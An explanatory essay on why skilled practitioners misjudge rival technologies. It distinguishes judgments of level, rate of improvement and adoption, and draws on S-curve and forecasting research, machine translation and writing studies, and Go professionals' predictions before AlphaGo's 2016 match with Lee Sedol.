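# Why Practitioners Underestimate Technologies That Replace Their Own Work, and What This Means for AI Forecasts

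## The three judgments a practitioner makes about a rival technology

A replacement technology is a new method that can do a trade's work without the trade's skill. Machine translation is an example for translators. The compiler, a program that turns readable instructions into the code a computer runs, was one for the programmers of the 1950s, who wrote that code by hand. Such a method usually starts out worse than the established one, and some later overtake it. People often claim that skilled workers see the change coming late because they judge the rival by its current version, find real faults in it, and miss how quickly those faults are disappearing. Kristina Grifantini made this point in MIT Technology Review's *Digital Watches and Pet Rocks* (2011), writing that it is "too tempting to focus on bugs in an early version" of a new technology. People now make a similar claim about artificial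 intelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI capabilities as having "consistently surprised experts for over a decade".

A practitioner is someone who earns a living by a skill that a new technology may take over. This definition excludes many of the people best remembered for bad forecasts. The doubters in Grifantini's story were a 1977 magazine columnist and some of the 635 digital-watch owners whom *Consumer Reports* had surveyed; she quotes no watchmaker. strategy+business' *A brief history of tech skepticism* includes William Henry Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, for saying in 1878 that Britain did not need the telephone because it had "plenty of messenger boys". The practitioners in that case were the messenger boys, and the list includes no forecast from any of them. People who build a new technology are also excluded unless it threatens their own work,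 as AI now does for many AI researchers.

To decide whether a rival technology threatens their work, practitioners must judge its level, its rate of improvement and its adoption. Level is how well the technology performs at a given date. Rate of improvement is how fast that performance changes. Adoption is when, and how widely, the trade will use it. Level and rate together give a capability forecast, which predicts when the technology will be able to do a task. This forecast also predicts the crossing point, the date when the technology matches the established method on the measure that decides its use. An adoption forecast predicts when people will use the technology for that task, and how many will. A translator who says that a machine's output is worse than her own, that it will stay worse, and that no publisher will ever buy it has made three separate claims, and the truth of one is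 little evidence for the other two.

### Level: how good it is now

Practical skill helps most in judging the technology's level. Practitioners look for defects all day and find out fairly soon whether they were right, and that training carries over to a machine's output.

In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English, based on scores from bilingual crowd workers. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology rank the same output against a human translation, with the surrounding sentences in view. For texts originally written in Chinese, the professionals put the human version 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's on a scale computed from the rankings, and the bilingual researchers put it 0.38 ahead. Agreement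 beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.25 between the professionals and 0.13 among the bilingual researchers. Neither figure is high, and there were only two professionals, but the result is consistent with earlier work in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did.

Creative writing shows the same difference on a larger scale. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) gave the same instructions to three language models and 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes, asking for short passages in the style of well-known authors. The writers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which, never judging their own. They preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of pairs, compared with 44 percent for the 131 lay judges, and agreed with one another far more than the lay judges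 did. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that non-specialists cannot reliably assess AI output on subjects such as geopolitics and health advice.

Practitioners in some fields seem to be reaching the limit of this kind of skill. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57 percent of AI-written academic texts and 64 percent of human ones, and another in which eight experienced reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery had trouble telling AI-generated abstracts from human ones. Identifying who wrote a text is a different skill from judging its quality, but a professional who cannot see any difference between human and machine work has lost the usual reason for saying that the machine is not yet good enough.

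### Rate: how fast it improves

Chakrabarty and Dhillon repeated their comparison with the same judges after training one of the three models further on the complete works of individual authors. This time the writers preferred the model's passages in 62 percent of pairs. When the researchers told them afterwards what they had chosen, one said that he "didn't think that it had progressed to that level". He had probably judged the passages well in both rounds, but his belief about what the technology could do was out of date. Extra training on the right books had been enough to make it so, without a new generation of model.

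An expert who evaluates a technology once can judge how good it is, but not how fast it is improving. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations of AI answers to text-based work tasks, made by people with experience of the work. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would receive it, with 7 meaning just good enough to use unedited. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models of spring 2024 reached that mark roughly 60 percent of the time, and those of the third quarter of 2025 more than 70 percent of the time. The graders made no forecasts, and the rate of improvement came from comparing their grades across the models' release dates. Extending the trend gives 88 to 97 percent by 2030, which Mertens and colleagues treat as an upper bound because growth in computing power may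 slow.

Psychologists have a good explanation for why skill at one activity should fail to carry over to another. Kahneman studied errors of judgment and Klein studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, but in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain stable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through practice with quick, clear feedback. A professional can therefore be excellent at one activity and ordinary at a closely related one, yet feel equally sure of both. A translator meets the two conditions when she judges a sentence. When she judges how fast translation software will improve, she may be drawing on only one or two such episodes in her career, and she finds out whether she was right years later. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision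 Making*, add that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task itself is predictable.

Improvement is partly predictable, but the patterns lie in long runs of data that few people see at work. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts for six energy technologies against their 2019 costs. Some forecasts came from specialists whom researchers had questioned, and others from formulas that extend past trends, for instance by assuming that cost falls as the amount installed grows. The formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often, but both methods' central estimates were too high for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from a research centre involved in the work. This is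 a modest sample, since the forecasts covered ten years at most and the six technologies are related. Still, these technologies were not replacing the specialists' own work, and formulas have no motives, so underestimating progress cannot always come from wishful thinking about one's job.

Experts may also be cautious for social reasons. Gambhir, an energy researcher quoted by Quartz, said that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 percent fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast.

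*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues that avoids this weakness. The researchers ask experts how complex a design is and how much tailoring it needs, which experts can judge reliably, rather than what it will cost in the future. They then look up how fast costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings. When they tried this on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. Even a good historical record needs careful interpretation, because performance often follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off.

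### Adoption: when the trade will use it

In judging whether a technology will be adopted, practitioners benefit less from knowing their craft than from knowing what surrounds it, such as who signs for the work, which mistakes cost money and what the client sends back. *Position* (2026) lists several factors that affect whether a capable AI system gets used, including costs, complementary investments, available data, governance constraints, managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance and the fit with later quality requirements. People in a trade deal with most of these every week and the technology's builders often do not, so a sceptical practitioner may well know more about them than an enthusiastic engineer. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) traces early overestimates of a technology's impact to a "systematic misunderstanding of demand", above all to neglect of dull obstacles such as procurement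 and compatibility. Mertens and colleagues note that their survey gave each model all the information it needed, whereas gathering that information in a real office can be hard, expensive or subject to regulation.

Practitioners seldom decide alone whether to adopt a technology. Managers, customers and regulators have a large say, and their standards differ from those of practitioners. The lay readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study leaned towards the machine's passages even in the first round, when the trained writers strongly preferred the human ones, and publishers sell mostly to lay readers. A practitioner who sees a defect that customers miss can be right about the technology's current quality and therefore expect adoption too late. Slow adoption in the early years is also weak evidence that it will stay slow. In the Bass model, a formula for adoption over time, some people adopt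 independently and others adopt because earlier adopters have, so the count can stay small for years before it climbs.

### Tasks and jobs

All three judgments concern a task, such as drafting a letter or reading a scan, and a job usually bundles many tasks. James Bessen of Boston University found, as Time reported, that only one of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation by 2010. That is only partly reassuring, because the count shows whether an occupation survived, not how many people still worked in it. Farming stayed in the census, but its share of the American workforce fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000. Workers can also lose their jobs without a machine learning to do them. Telegraph operators disappeared because their technology became obsolete, as the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how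 many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) notes.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure to AI, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as "separate stages". How one stage leads to the next depends partly on how easily a job's tasks can be separated. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. If the tasks separate easily, AI takes over one and the job narrows, and workers lose out once lower prices no longer bring in enough extra customers. If they do not, AI improves the work but the human stays because, as Garicano and colleagues write, "labor markets price jobs, not tasks".

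Practitioners who say "A machine cannot do my job" may be right if the job's tasks are tightly bundled, and they are well placed to know how tightly. But even if a machine cannot do the whole job, it may be able to do the tasks that bring in most of the money.

### Why the famous cases mislead

The best-known stories cannot show how often practitioners err. The strategy+business list contains fourteen dismissals, from the railway to the iPhone, and every one concerns a technology that went on to succeed. People who dismissed a technology that then failed were right, but hardly anyone quotes them. There are also many mistakes in the other direction. Fortune (2026) recalled the claim that truck drivers would be obsolete as soon as 2019, and ITIF's *We Need Caution When Predicting The Future Of Work* (2023) cited an earlier ITIF study that judged only 10 percent of experts' technology predictions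 from 1990 to 2007 accurate and many of them too optimistic. Those experts were mostly not practitioners in the strict sense, so the figure is not an error rate for translators or surgeons, but it is a reason not to presume that sceptics are usually wrong.

### The short answer

When practitioners do underestimate a rival technology, several errors can explain it. They assume it will stay about as good as it was when they saw it, particularly if they tried it once, early, and put it aside. They judge it by the standards of their craft, including some that buyers would gladly drop. They see it as a version of what already exists. In a talk to radiologists reported by the RSNA Daily Bulletin, Zeynep Tufekci recalled that the Catholic Church expected the printing press to bring more Latin Bibles, and that the press went on to help bring about the Reformation. Practitioners also expect other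 occupations to suffer more than their own, an instance of comparative optimism, the tendency to think bad events are likelier to happen to others than to oneself. They mistake slow early uptake for a sign that the technology does not work. And they assume that if their job as a whole is safe, each task in it is safe too.

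## How replacement technologies improve

Misjudging how fast a rival technology improves can alone put a practitioner's estimate of the crossing point off by ten years or more. The usual account of how this rate changes over a technology's life is the S-curve, which the consultant Richard Foster popularized among managers in 1986. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) explain the reasoning behind the curve before testing it. Progress is slow at first, while developers are still solving basic problems. It speeds up once they solve them, which attracts more researchers and money. It levels off either because the technology is nearing a limit of size or scale or because firms have started investing in something else.

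The logistic curve is a common formula for such a path:

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

P(t) is performance at time t, and L is the limit that performance approaches but never passes. The date t₀ is the midpoint, when performance reaches half of L, and k sets how steeply the curve climbs. The number e is about 2.718. Long before the midpoint, the term e^(−k(t − t₀)) is very large, so performance is a tiny fraction of L. At the midpoint, the term equals 1, so performance is L/2. Long after the midpoint, the term is close to zero, so performance is just below L.

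The "slow" start is slow only in points. On a logistic curve, performance grows at a proportional rate of k × (1 − P/L), so percentage growth is fastest at the very beginning. A technology at a tenth of its limit is still growing at nine-tenths of its top percentage rate, and one at half its limit is growing at half that rate. A score that goes from 2 to 3 has risen by 50 percent, but to someone who needs 100 it looks like no progress at all. (Adoption often follows an S-shaped path too, but that curve counts users and has different causes.)

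### When a rival overtakes

Suppose that an established method scores 100 on the measure that decides its use and gains 2 percent a year, while a rival scores 20 and gains 30 percent a year. Steady percentage growth is a fair approximation to the early part of an S-curve. After t years the established method scores 100 × 1.02^t and the rival 20 × 1.30^t. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the crossing point:

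t = ln(100/20) / ln(1.30/1.02) = 1.609 / 0.243 ≈ 6.6 years

| Year | Established method | Rival gaining 30% a year | That rival as a share of the established method | Rival gaining 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| 2 | 104 | 34 | 32% | 24 |
| 4 | 108 | 57 | 53% | 29 |
| 6 | 113 | 97 | 86% | 35 |
| 8 | 117 | 163 | 139% | 43 |

After 3.3 years, halfway to the point where it matches the established method, the rival is still only about 45 percent as good. An expert who tests it then will correctly judge it less than half as good as her own work. The gap narrows from 80 points to 59 in those 3.3 years, then closes completely in the next 3.3.

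Suppose an observer agrees about both scores but thinks the rival gains 10 percent a year. By the same formula, the rival will catch up in about 21 years. After one year the scores will be 102 and 22, so the gap will still be exactly 80 points. A 50-year-old practitioner who believes this will expect to retire before the rival catches up.

Misjudging the rival's current level distorts the forecast much less than misjudging its rate of improvement. An observer who gives the rival 10 points instead of 20, but has the rate right, expects the crossing after 9.5 years, about three years too late. Underestimating the rate makes the expected date almost fifteen years too late, because the error compounds every year. Practitioners are best at judging the level, so their expertise helps less with predicting the date.

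Rates of improvement range from 3.1 to 65 percent a year across technologies, according to *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018). A rival that starts at 20 against the same established method would need about 150 years to catch up at the slowest rate and a little over three at the fastest.

Benson and Magee also tested whether use of a new technology takes off when its performance overtakes the old one's. They calculated how many music albums a dollar would deliver, by post on CD or over an internet connection, and did the same for five-minute video clips, with DVDs in place of CDs. For albums, the internet overtook the post in 1998, and its share of listening began to climb in 1999. For video clips, it overtook the post in 2002, a year after use began to climb. The dates fit well, but these are only two cases, and the researchers knew how both had ended.

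The dates also depend heavily on which task is measured. When Benson and Magee replaced the album with a three-minute song, the crossing moved from 1998 to 1992. When they replaced the video clip with a feature film, it moved from 2002 to 2007, the year Netflix announced its streaming service. So in 2002 a person who rented out films by post could have been right that the internet was inadequate for delivering films, although it was already good enough for clips. A practitioner and an outsider who disagree about whether a rival technology has caught up may be judging it on different tasks.

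### Why early results cannot show the limit

The S-curve gives a reason to expect the rival to level off somewhere, but its early part contains almost no information about where. The early curve is therefore weak evidence for a sceptic who accepts this arithmetic but expects the rival to level off before it catches up.

Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the logistic formula is negligible, so the formula is approximately L × e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt). Early measurements are enough to estimate the growth rate k and the product L × e^(−kt₀), but not to separate the limit L from the midpoint t₀. For example, doubling the limit and moving the midpoint later by ln 2/k years leaves the product unchanged and the early curve almost unchanged.

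Suppose two rivals both scored 6 five years ago and both score 20 today, but one has a limit of 90 and the other a limit of 1,000. If both follow logistic curves, their scores were never more than about a third of a point apart in those five years, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. Ten years from now, the rival with the lower limit will score about 74. It will never match the established method, which will have reached 122. The other will score about 189, having overtaken the established method in the eighth year from now. Its yearly gains will not start to shrink until it scores 500, so the slowdown that would reveal its limit comes long after it has taken the lead.

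Forecasting that a rival technology will stall therefore requires knowing what limits it. Even specialists with that knowledge disagree. In a 1992 study of disk drive makers, Clayton Christensen found that components improved along S-curves across the industry, but the curves flattened at different levels in different firms. Some firms kept getting large gains from components that competitors had treated as exhausted. Christensen argued that a forecast of maturity may cause a curve to flatten as well as result from it, since engineers who believe a component is near its limit stop working on it.

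Those engineers designed the components and staked their firms' money on the answer. A translator or surgeon who says a rival technology is close to its limit usually knows much less about what determines that limit.

### Flat spells and jumps

It is also doubtful that most technologies follow S-curves. In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2010) collected the performance histories of 36 technologies in seven markets, including lighting, computer memory, monitors and painkillers. They defined a technology by its scientific principle, so incandescent bulbs, fluorescent lamps and LEDs count as three technologies, however many designs each has gone through. They included every technology ever sold in those markets, which largely protects their figures from the selection effect of counting only the cases people remember.

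Most of the 36 technologies improved in spurts, often with long periods of no improvement in between, rather than along an S-curve. Gas-discharge lighting did not improve for many years, while arc-discharge lamps improved every few years and overtook it. After almost two decades, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. One technology's lead over another can therefore be temporary. The worked example, with its two smooth lines, does not allow for this.

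In Sood and Tellis' data, 45 percent of new technologies neither passed the leading technology in performance nor helped a firm pass the market leader in sales. Someone who had dismissed every newcomer would have been right nearly half the time, and more often if the data had included inventions that never went on sale. Newcomers are normally both worse and more expensive than the established method. Only 12 percent of those that started out worse cost less than the leading technology when they entered, which contradicts Christensen's later theory that the dangerous newcomer is typically inferior and cheaper.

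If progress comes in jumps, smooth curves should forecast it badly. Sood and colleagues tested this on 25 technologies. They set aside the last five years of each record, up to 2009, fitted several models to the earlier years, and compared the forecasts with what had happened. Their own model, Step And Wait, uses the technology's own history and those of other technologies to estimate how long it will go without improving and how large the next jump will be.

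Step And Wait did best, with a median error of about 22 percent after conversion from the study's logarithmic scale. The logistic curve missed by about 31 percent. Steady exponential growth, the pattern behind Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), missed by about 57 percent. A forecast of no change in performance missed by only 27 percent, so it was more accurate than every smooth curve. This was still true when the researchers gave the smooth curves extra information, such as the number of competing technologies in the market.

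This supports practitioners who assume that a rival technology will stay as it is. Over five years, that assumption forecasts a typical technology better than an S-curve does. But a median gives no extra weight to very large misses, and those tend to be the cases that matter to a trade. For LED lighting, all eight of the fitted models were wrong by a factor of three or four on average. Optical storage, the technology of the CD and DVD, also shows why a long period without improvement is weak evidence that a technology has stopped improving. From its history, Step And Wait estimates almost eleven years between improvements, and then a gain of about 3.6 times, so someone could see no change for a decade and wrongly conclude that none was coming. Software can jump much sooner, as the Go program AlphaGo did in the five months between two of its matches.

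### How far the record can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the cost of technologies rather than their performance, and were more hopeful about trends. Their data cover 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk and beer. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so each year it changes by the technology's average rate of improvement plus a random shock. Shocks persist in this model, so a bad year raises the starting cost for every year after it.

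To forecast a technology's cost, Farmer and Lafond averaged its last five yearly changes and extended that average from the latest known cost. They did this from every possible starting year in each cost record, using only the data up to that year, which produced more than 6,000 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. They mainly wanted to measure how wrong such forecasts usually are, so that anyone making a new one can attach realistic probabilities to it.

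The errors grew with distance in a regular way. In the simple version of the model, the squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate. The τ comes from random shocks that pile up. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the rate of improvement slightly wrong and then repeating the mistake every year. With five years of data the two parts are equal for a forecast five years ahead, and for one 20 years ahead the part due to the wrong rate is four times as large. Even with good records and no stake in the outcome, then, a forecaster's main difficulty over the long run is the one practitioners have, which is getting the rate right.

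The formula turns the single date in the worked example into a range. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, and their fitted line implies that one improving at 30 percent a year would typically fluctuate by about 22 percent a year. If the 30 percent is estimated from five years of records, the rival has about a one-in-six chance of having caught up after four years and about a four-in-five chance after thirteen. The best single estimate is still about 6.6 years, but presenting either that figure or "not for twenty years" as firm gives a practitioner false precision.

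Farmer and Lafond's result applies to technologies that are already improving. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Nuclear power and solar panels both came into use in the second half of the 1950s. By 2013, the inflation-adjusted price of a watt of solar capacity had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while electricity from new nuclear plants had become two or three times as expensive. For several decades, specialists' forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. Energy experts have been too optimistic about some technologies and too pessimistic about others. Farmer and Lafond list herding and vested interests among the reasons to be careful with expert opinion, but they recommend using it alongside the statistics.

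The hopeful result for costs and the poor showing of smooth curves for performance conflict less than they seem to. Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale each year on one technical measure, such as screen resolution. This figure stays flat until someone launches a better product. They did not include cost, which can keep falling between launches as manufacturers learn. A technology may therefore be getting much cheaper while the performance of its best product stays the same, and a practitioner who checks only whether the rival performs better can miss this.

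Changing the formula rarely corrects a forecast, because the two main methods are usually wrong together when a trend breaks. One method extends the trend over time. The other uses Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that in the vast majority of cases they erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

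### The sailing-ship effect

So far the established method has improved by a steady 2 percent a year, whatever its rival did. But its makers and users may respond to the threat by improving it faster. *The “sailing-ship effect” as a technological principle* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2021) defines the sailing-ship effect as the process in which people deliberately try to improve an established technology as a competitor emerges. The name comes from the nineteenth century, when sailing ships improved greatly during their long competition with steam.

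Such a response would delay a crossing more often than prevent it. In the worked example, if the established method's rate of improvement rose immediately from 2 to 10 percent a year and stayed there, the crossing would move from 6.6 years to 9.6. The method would have to match its rival's 30 percent to stay ahead for good. Still, three years can matter a great deal to someone near the end of a career, and a practitioner who expects her own trade to improve under pressure has reason to expect a later crossing than a simple trend would imply.

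Historians and economists disagree about whether the sailing ship effect is common, or even real. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two cases that others had treated as model examples and found the effect in neither. He looked more briefly at two other cases, with similar results, and concluded that the effect is probably rare, if it exists at all. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, argues that builders modernised sailing ships before steamships had become effective competitors, so the improvement could not have been a reaction to them.

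In *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023) ran a new statistical analysis of the contest between sail and steam and found that the effect did occur. Mendonça's later work also complicates his earlier verdict. In *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, Damásio and Mendonça (2022) measured progress by the average size of British merchant ships from 1865 to 1914, since larger hulls carry cargo more cheaply. A standard linear test showed no link in either direction between growth in sailing ships and growth in steamships. They then sorted each year's growth into five classes, from very slow to very fast, and used a method that can detect non-linear links. This time, changes in sailing ships followed changes in steamships, but not the reverse.

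That is weak evidence for a deliberate response, because it rests on fifty yearly observations and the answer depends on the method. Damásio and Mendonça also point out that new hull materials and framing methods could make both kinds of ship larger, so shipbuilders may have been using the same advances without reacting to one another. Mendonça's 2013 argument and the later study could both be right, since the first concerns modernisation before steam was a serious threat and the second begins once it was. De Liso (2026), in *Technological paradigms, sailing-ship effect, presumptive anomaly*, still treats the effect as a general reason why a threatened technology may get "a new lease of life".

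Data from other markets tend to support Howells. Sood and colleagues found that as more technologies compete in a market, each improves in smaller steps and less often, as one would expect if rivals divide a limited pool of money and researchers. This is an average over old and new technologies, so it does not rule out that an old technology in a particular trade improved faster when a new one threatened it.

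In computer monitors, such a defence gained the older technology a few years. Liquid-crystal screens first passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996. Sony kept investing in tubes and brought out a flat-screen version, and tubes regained the lead before losing it for good in 2001. Samsung, which had backed liquid crystal, became the world's largest maker of liquid-crystal monitors, and in 2006 Sony turned to it for a joint venture to produce them.

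## Judging the version in front of you: Go professionals and AlphaGo

Practitioners seldom attach a date and a score to their doubts about a rival technology. Go professionals did so in early 2016, and a match tested their forecasts within weeks. Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. China, Japan and South Korea have professional players, ranked from 1 dan up to 9 dan.

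In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, by five games to none. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016, when it published the games. A match against Lee Sedol, a South Korean 9-dan player with 18 international titles, was to follow in March. Professionals therefore had six weeks to study games played by a version that was already more than three months old.

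Even the October result had surprised them. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Fan says he had expected to win. Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, who refereed the match, also thought Fan would win. Manning said Go players had expected computers to reach professional level eventually, but not for another ten years or so. Before the match, the best programs had beaten 9-dan players only with a head start of four or five stones.

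### The errors in the October games

The professionals who reviewed the games found real faults. *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol* (2016), a blog post, collects their comments. An Younggil, an 8-dan player, thought the program had a poor grasp of *sente*, the initiative a player gains by making a move the opponent has to answer. He also thought it misjudged complicated *ko* fights, in which the players take turns recapturing the same point. Kang Dongyoon, 9 dan, saw "huge mistakes" in positions that call for standard play. Kim Myungwan, also 9 dan, said the program struggled to relate one part of the board to another.

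Rémi Coulom, who writes Go programs, had a technical explanation for Kim's complaint. Each layer of AlphaGo's neural network passes information only a point or two across the board. With one layer that reaches two points and eleven that reach one, a fight could affect the network's output for points no more than 13 away, on a board 19 points wide.

Some of these criticisms may have been too harsh. AlphaGo chose the move with the highest chance of winning, whatever the margin, so it would give up points when ahead. In the second game against Lee, commentators called its 167th move a blatant mistake, and An later suggested that such slack moves showed the game was already won. But the professionals' overall verdict on the October version was sound. On 6 March, American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol confident about upcoming match with AlphaGO* (2016) described a consensus that the program would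 have lost to a top professional in October.

### The predictions for March

Lee Sedol predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1, as Youkyung Lee (2016) of the Associated Press reported on 22 February in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*. He thought that AlphaGo had played slightly below his level in its October games, and he told another news agency that four or five months "isn't enough time to challenge me". He said that in a year or two "it will be really hard to guess the results".

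Most of the leading players whose forecasts are on record agreed with him. Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, had believed that no machine would beat the best humans for at least ten years. The Fan games changed his mind, but he still expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1. Kang expected AlphaGo to win at least one game but lose the match, though he added that he would have feared the result if he were Lee.

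Two experienced professionals made conditional forecasts, both correct under the conditions they stated. Kim said an AlphaGo victory was "not going to happen" unless the program improved significantly by March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGo "plays just like a human," says top ranked Go player* (2016). He thought it would probably need a handicap at its current level. Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the Korean team, said that Lee would win easily if the program still played as it had against Fan, but that no outsider knew how much it had improved since.

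Hajin Lee, a Go professional and the secretary general of the International Go Federation, at first assumed that the challengers did not understand how strong Lee Sedol was. Then she heard more about AlphaGo and was "just amazed how strong it was". She told Nature that each side had a 50 percent chance.

Outsiders were divided as well. Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist whose program solved draughts, said he would put his money on the human, although he thought AlphaGo could overtake the best players "within a year or two". In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), a poll of 113 voters on a forum for Go enthusiasts, 71 percent chose Lee, 20 percent chose AlphaGo and 9 percent thought it too close to call. More than half of all voters expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1. The crowd on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was more favourable to AlphaGo. In the discussion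 of *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), one forecaster noted before the match that the crowd gave the program a 55 percent chance.

Lee became less confident on 8 March, the day before the first game, after watching Google's presentation of how AlphaGo worked. *Go master* (Youkyung Lee, 2016) reports that he then said a machine might be able to imitate human intuition, and that he could lose if he made mistakes. He lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the fifth. In *8 years later* (2024), an article for Google, he wrote that he had expected an easy victory and had "underestimated just how powerful AI could be".

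### What the ratings imply

Go players, like chess players, compare their strength with Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected share of the games:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

Two players with equal ratings should each win half their games, and a player 200 points ahead should win about three in four. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) gave the version of AlphaGo that played Fan a rating of 3,144 and the version that played Lee 3,739. Lee's rating before the match was 3,515 on GoRatings, a website that ranks professionals by their results.

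The October version was therefore 371 points behind Lee. Since 10^(371/400) is about 8.5, its expected score was 1/9.5, or roughly one game in ten. The March version was 224 points ahead, which gives an expected score of 78 percent. If the games are independent, the odds for a five-game match can be calculated from these figures.

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating | Chance of beating Lee in one game | Expected wins in five games | Chance of winning the match | Chance of Lee winning 5–0 or 4–1 |
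|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 3,144 | 11% | 0.5 | 1% | 91% |
| March 2016 | 3,739 | 78% | 3.9 | 93% | 1% |

Lee's forecast would have been excellent for a match in October. He and most of his colleagues were right about the program's level but wrong about its rate of improvement, which is the more serious mistake, as the crossing example showed. His predicted score of 5–0 or 4–1 was more accurate than his description of the program as slightly weaker, since he would have had only about a 41 percent chance of winning by either score against an opponent 100 rating points behind him.

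AlphaGo gained 595 points in five months, or about 119 a month. If it gained them evenly, it drew level with Lee around the middle of January, before DeepMind had published the Fan games, though its real progress may have been much less even. Either way, the professionals were studying an outdated version and could not learn from the games what DeepMind was changing. According to Silver and colleagues, the main changes were larger networks, longer training, and a new way of learning to judge who was winning. AlphaGo now learned this from the results of fast games that the whole program played against itself, whereas the earlier version had learned from games played by one of its networks alone.

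The networks still had only 12 layers of the kind Coulom had described, so the limit he pointed out probably remained in March, but it did not decide the match.

### How far to trust the ratings

The 78 percent figure for March is partly circular. Silver and colleagues estimated the ratings mainly from a tournament among programs, which gives AlphaGo unrealistically high ratings because of what they call self-play bias. A program trained against versions of itself can beat related programs by margins that need not carry over to human opponents. To correct for this, they included the results of the matches against Fan and Lee. But four wins in five games imply a gap of about 240 points on their own, close to the 224 in the ratings. The 78 percent may therefore be little more than the match result expressed as a probability, so it is not independent evidence that the result was likely.

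The time limits also differed, with five seconds for each move in the tournament and two hours plus overtime for each side in Seoul. The ratings come from different pools of players as well. Lee earned his 3,515 against human professionals, while AlphaGo's rating comes largely from games against other programs, and only its few games against humans connect the two pools. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the ratings of unchanged programs can shift significantly when researchers change which other programs take part.

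The October rating depends heavily on Fan's own rating, which was uncertain. GoRatings placed him at 2,916 on the basis of only 11 games, and a forum member noticed in February that three more wins had raised him to 3,013. If the October version was 100 points stronger than its published rating, it would have won about 17 percent of its games against Lee and had a 4 percent chance of winning the match, so the professionals would still have been right about its level.

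The evidence that AlphaGo improved quickly does not depend on the March rating. A program with an 11 percent chance of winning each game would win at least four out of five about once in 1,750 matches, and one with a 17 percent chance would do so about once in 250. The version that Lee faced was therefore almost certainly much stronger than the one Fan had faced. It is less clear how much stronger than Lee it was, because a player exactly equal to him would win at least four games out of five almost a fifth of the time.

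### Ke Jie and the next version

After AlphaGo won its first two games in Seoul, Ke Jie revised his forecast and gave himself a 60 to 70 percent chance of beating it, according to a memo that Hyung-Gu Lynn of the University of British Columbia wrote during the match. By the Elo formula, those odds correspond to a rating some 70 to 150 points above AlphaGo's. His estimate was plausible for the version he was watching. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post that followed the rankings through the match, records that GoRatings still ranked Ke first after the fifth game, with AlphaGo second and Lee fifth.

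Ke had seen the program improve enormously in five months, but his estimate still described only the latest version. In January 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Master, beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. Silver and colleagues rated it at 4,858, which is 1,119 points above the version that had beaten Lee. Ke lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in May 2017.

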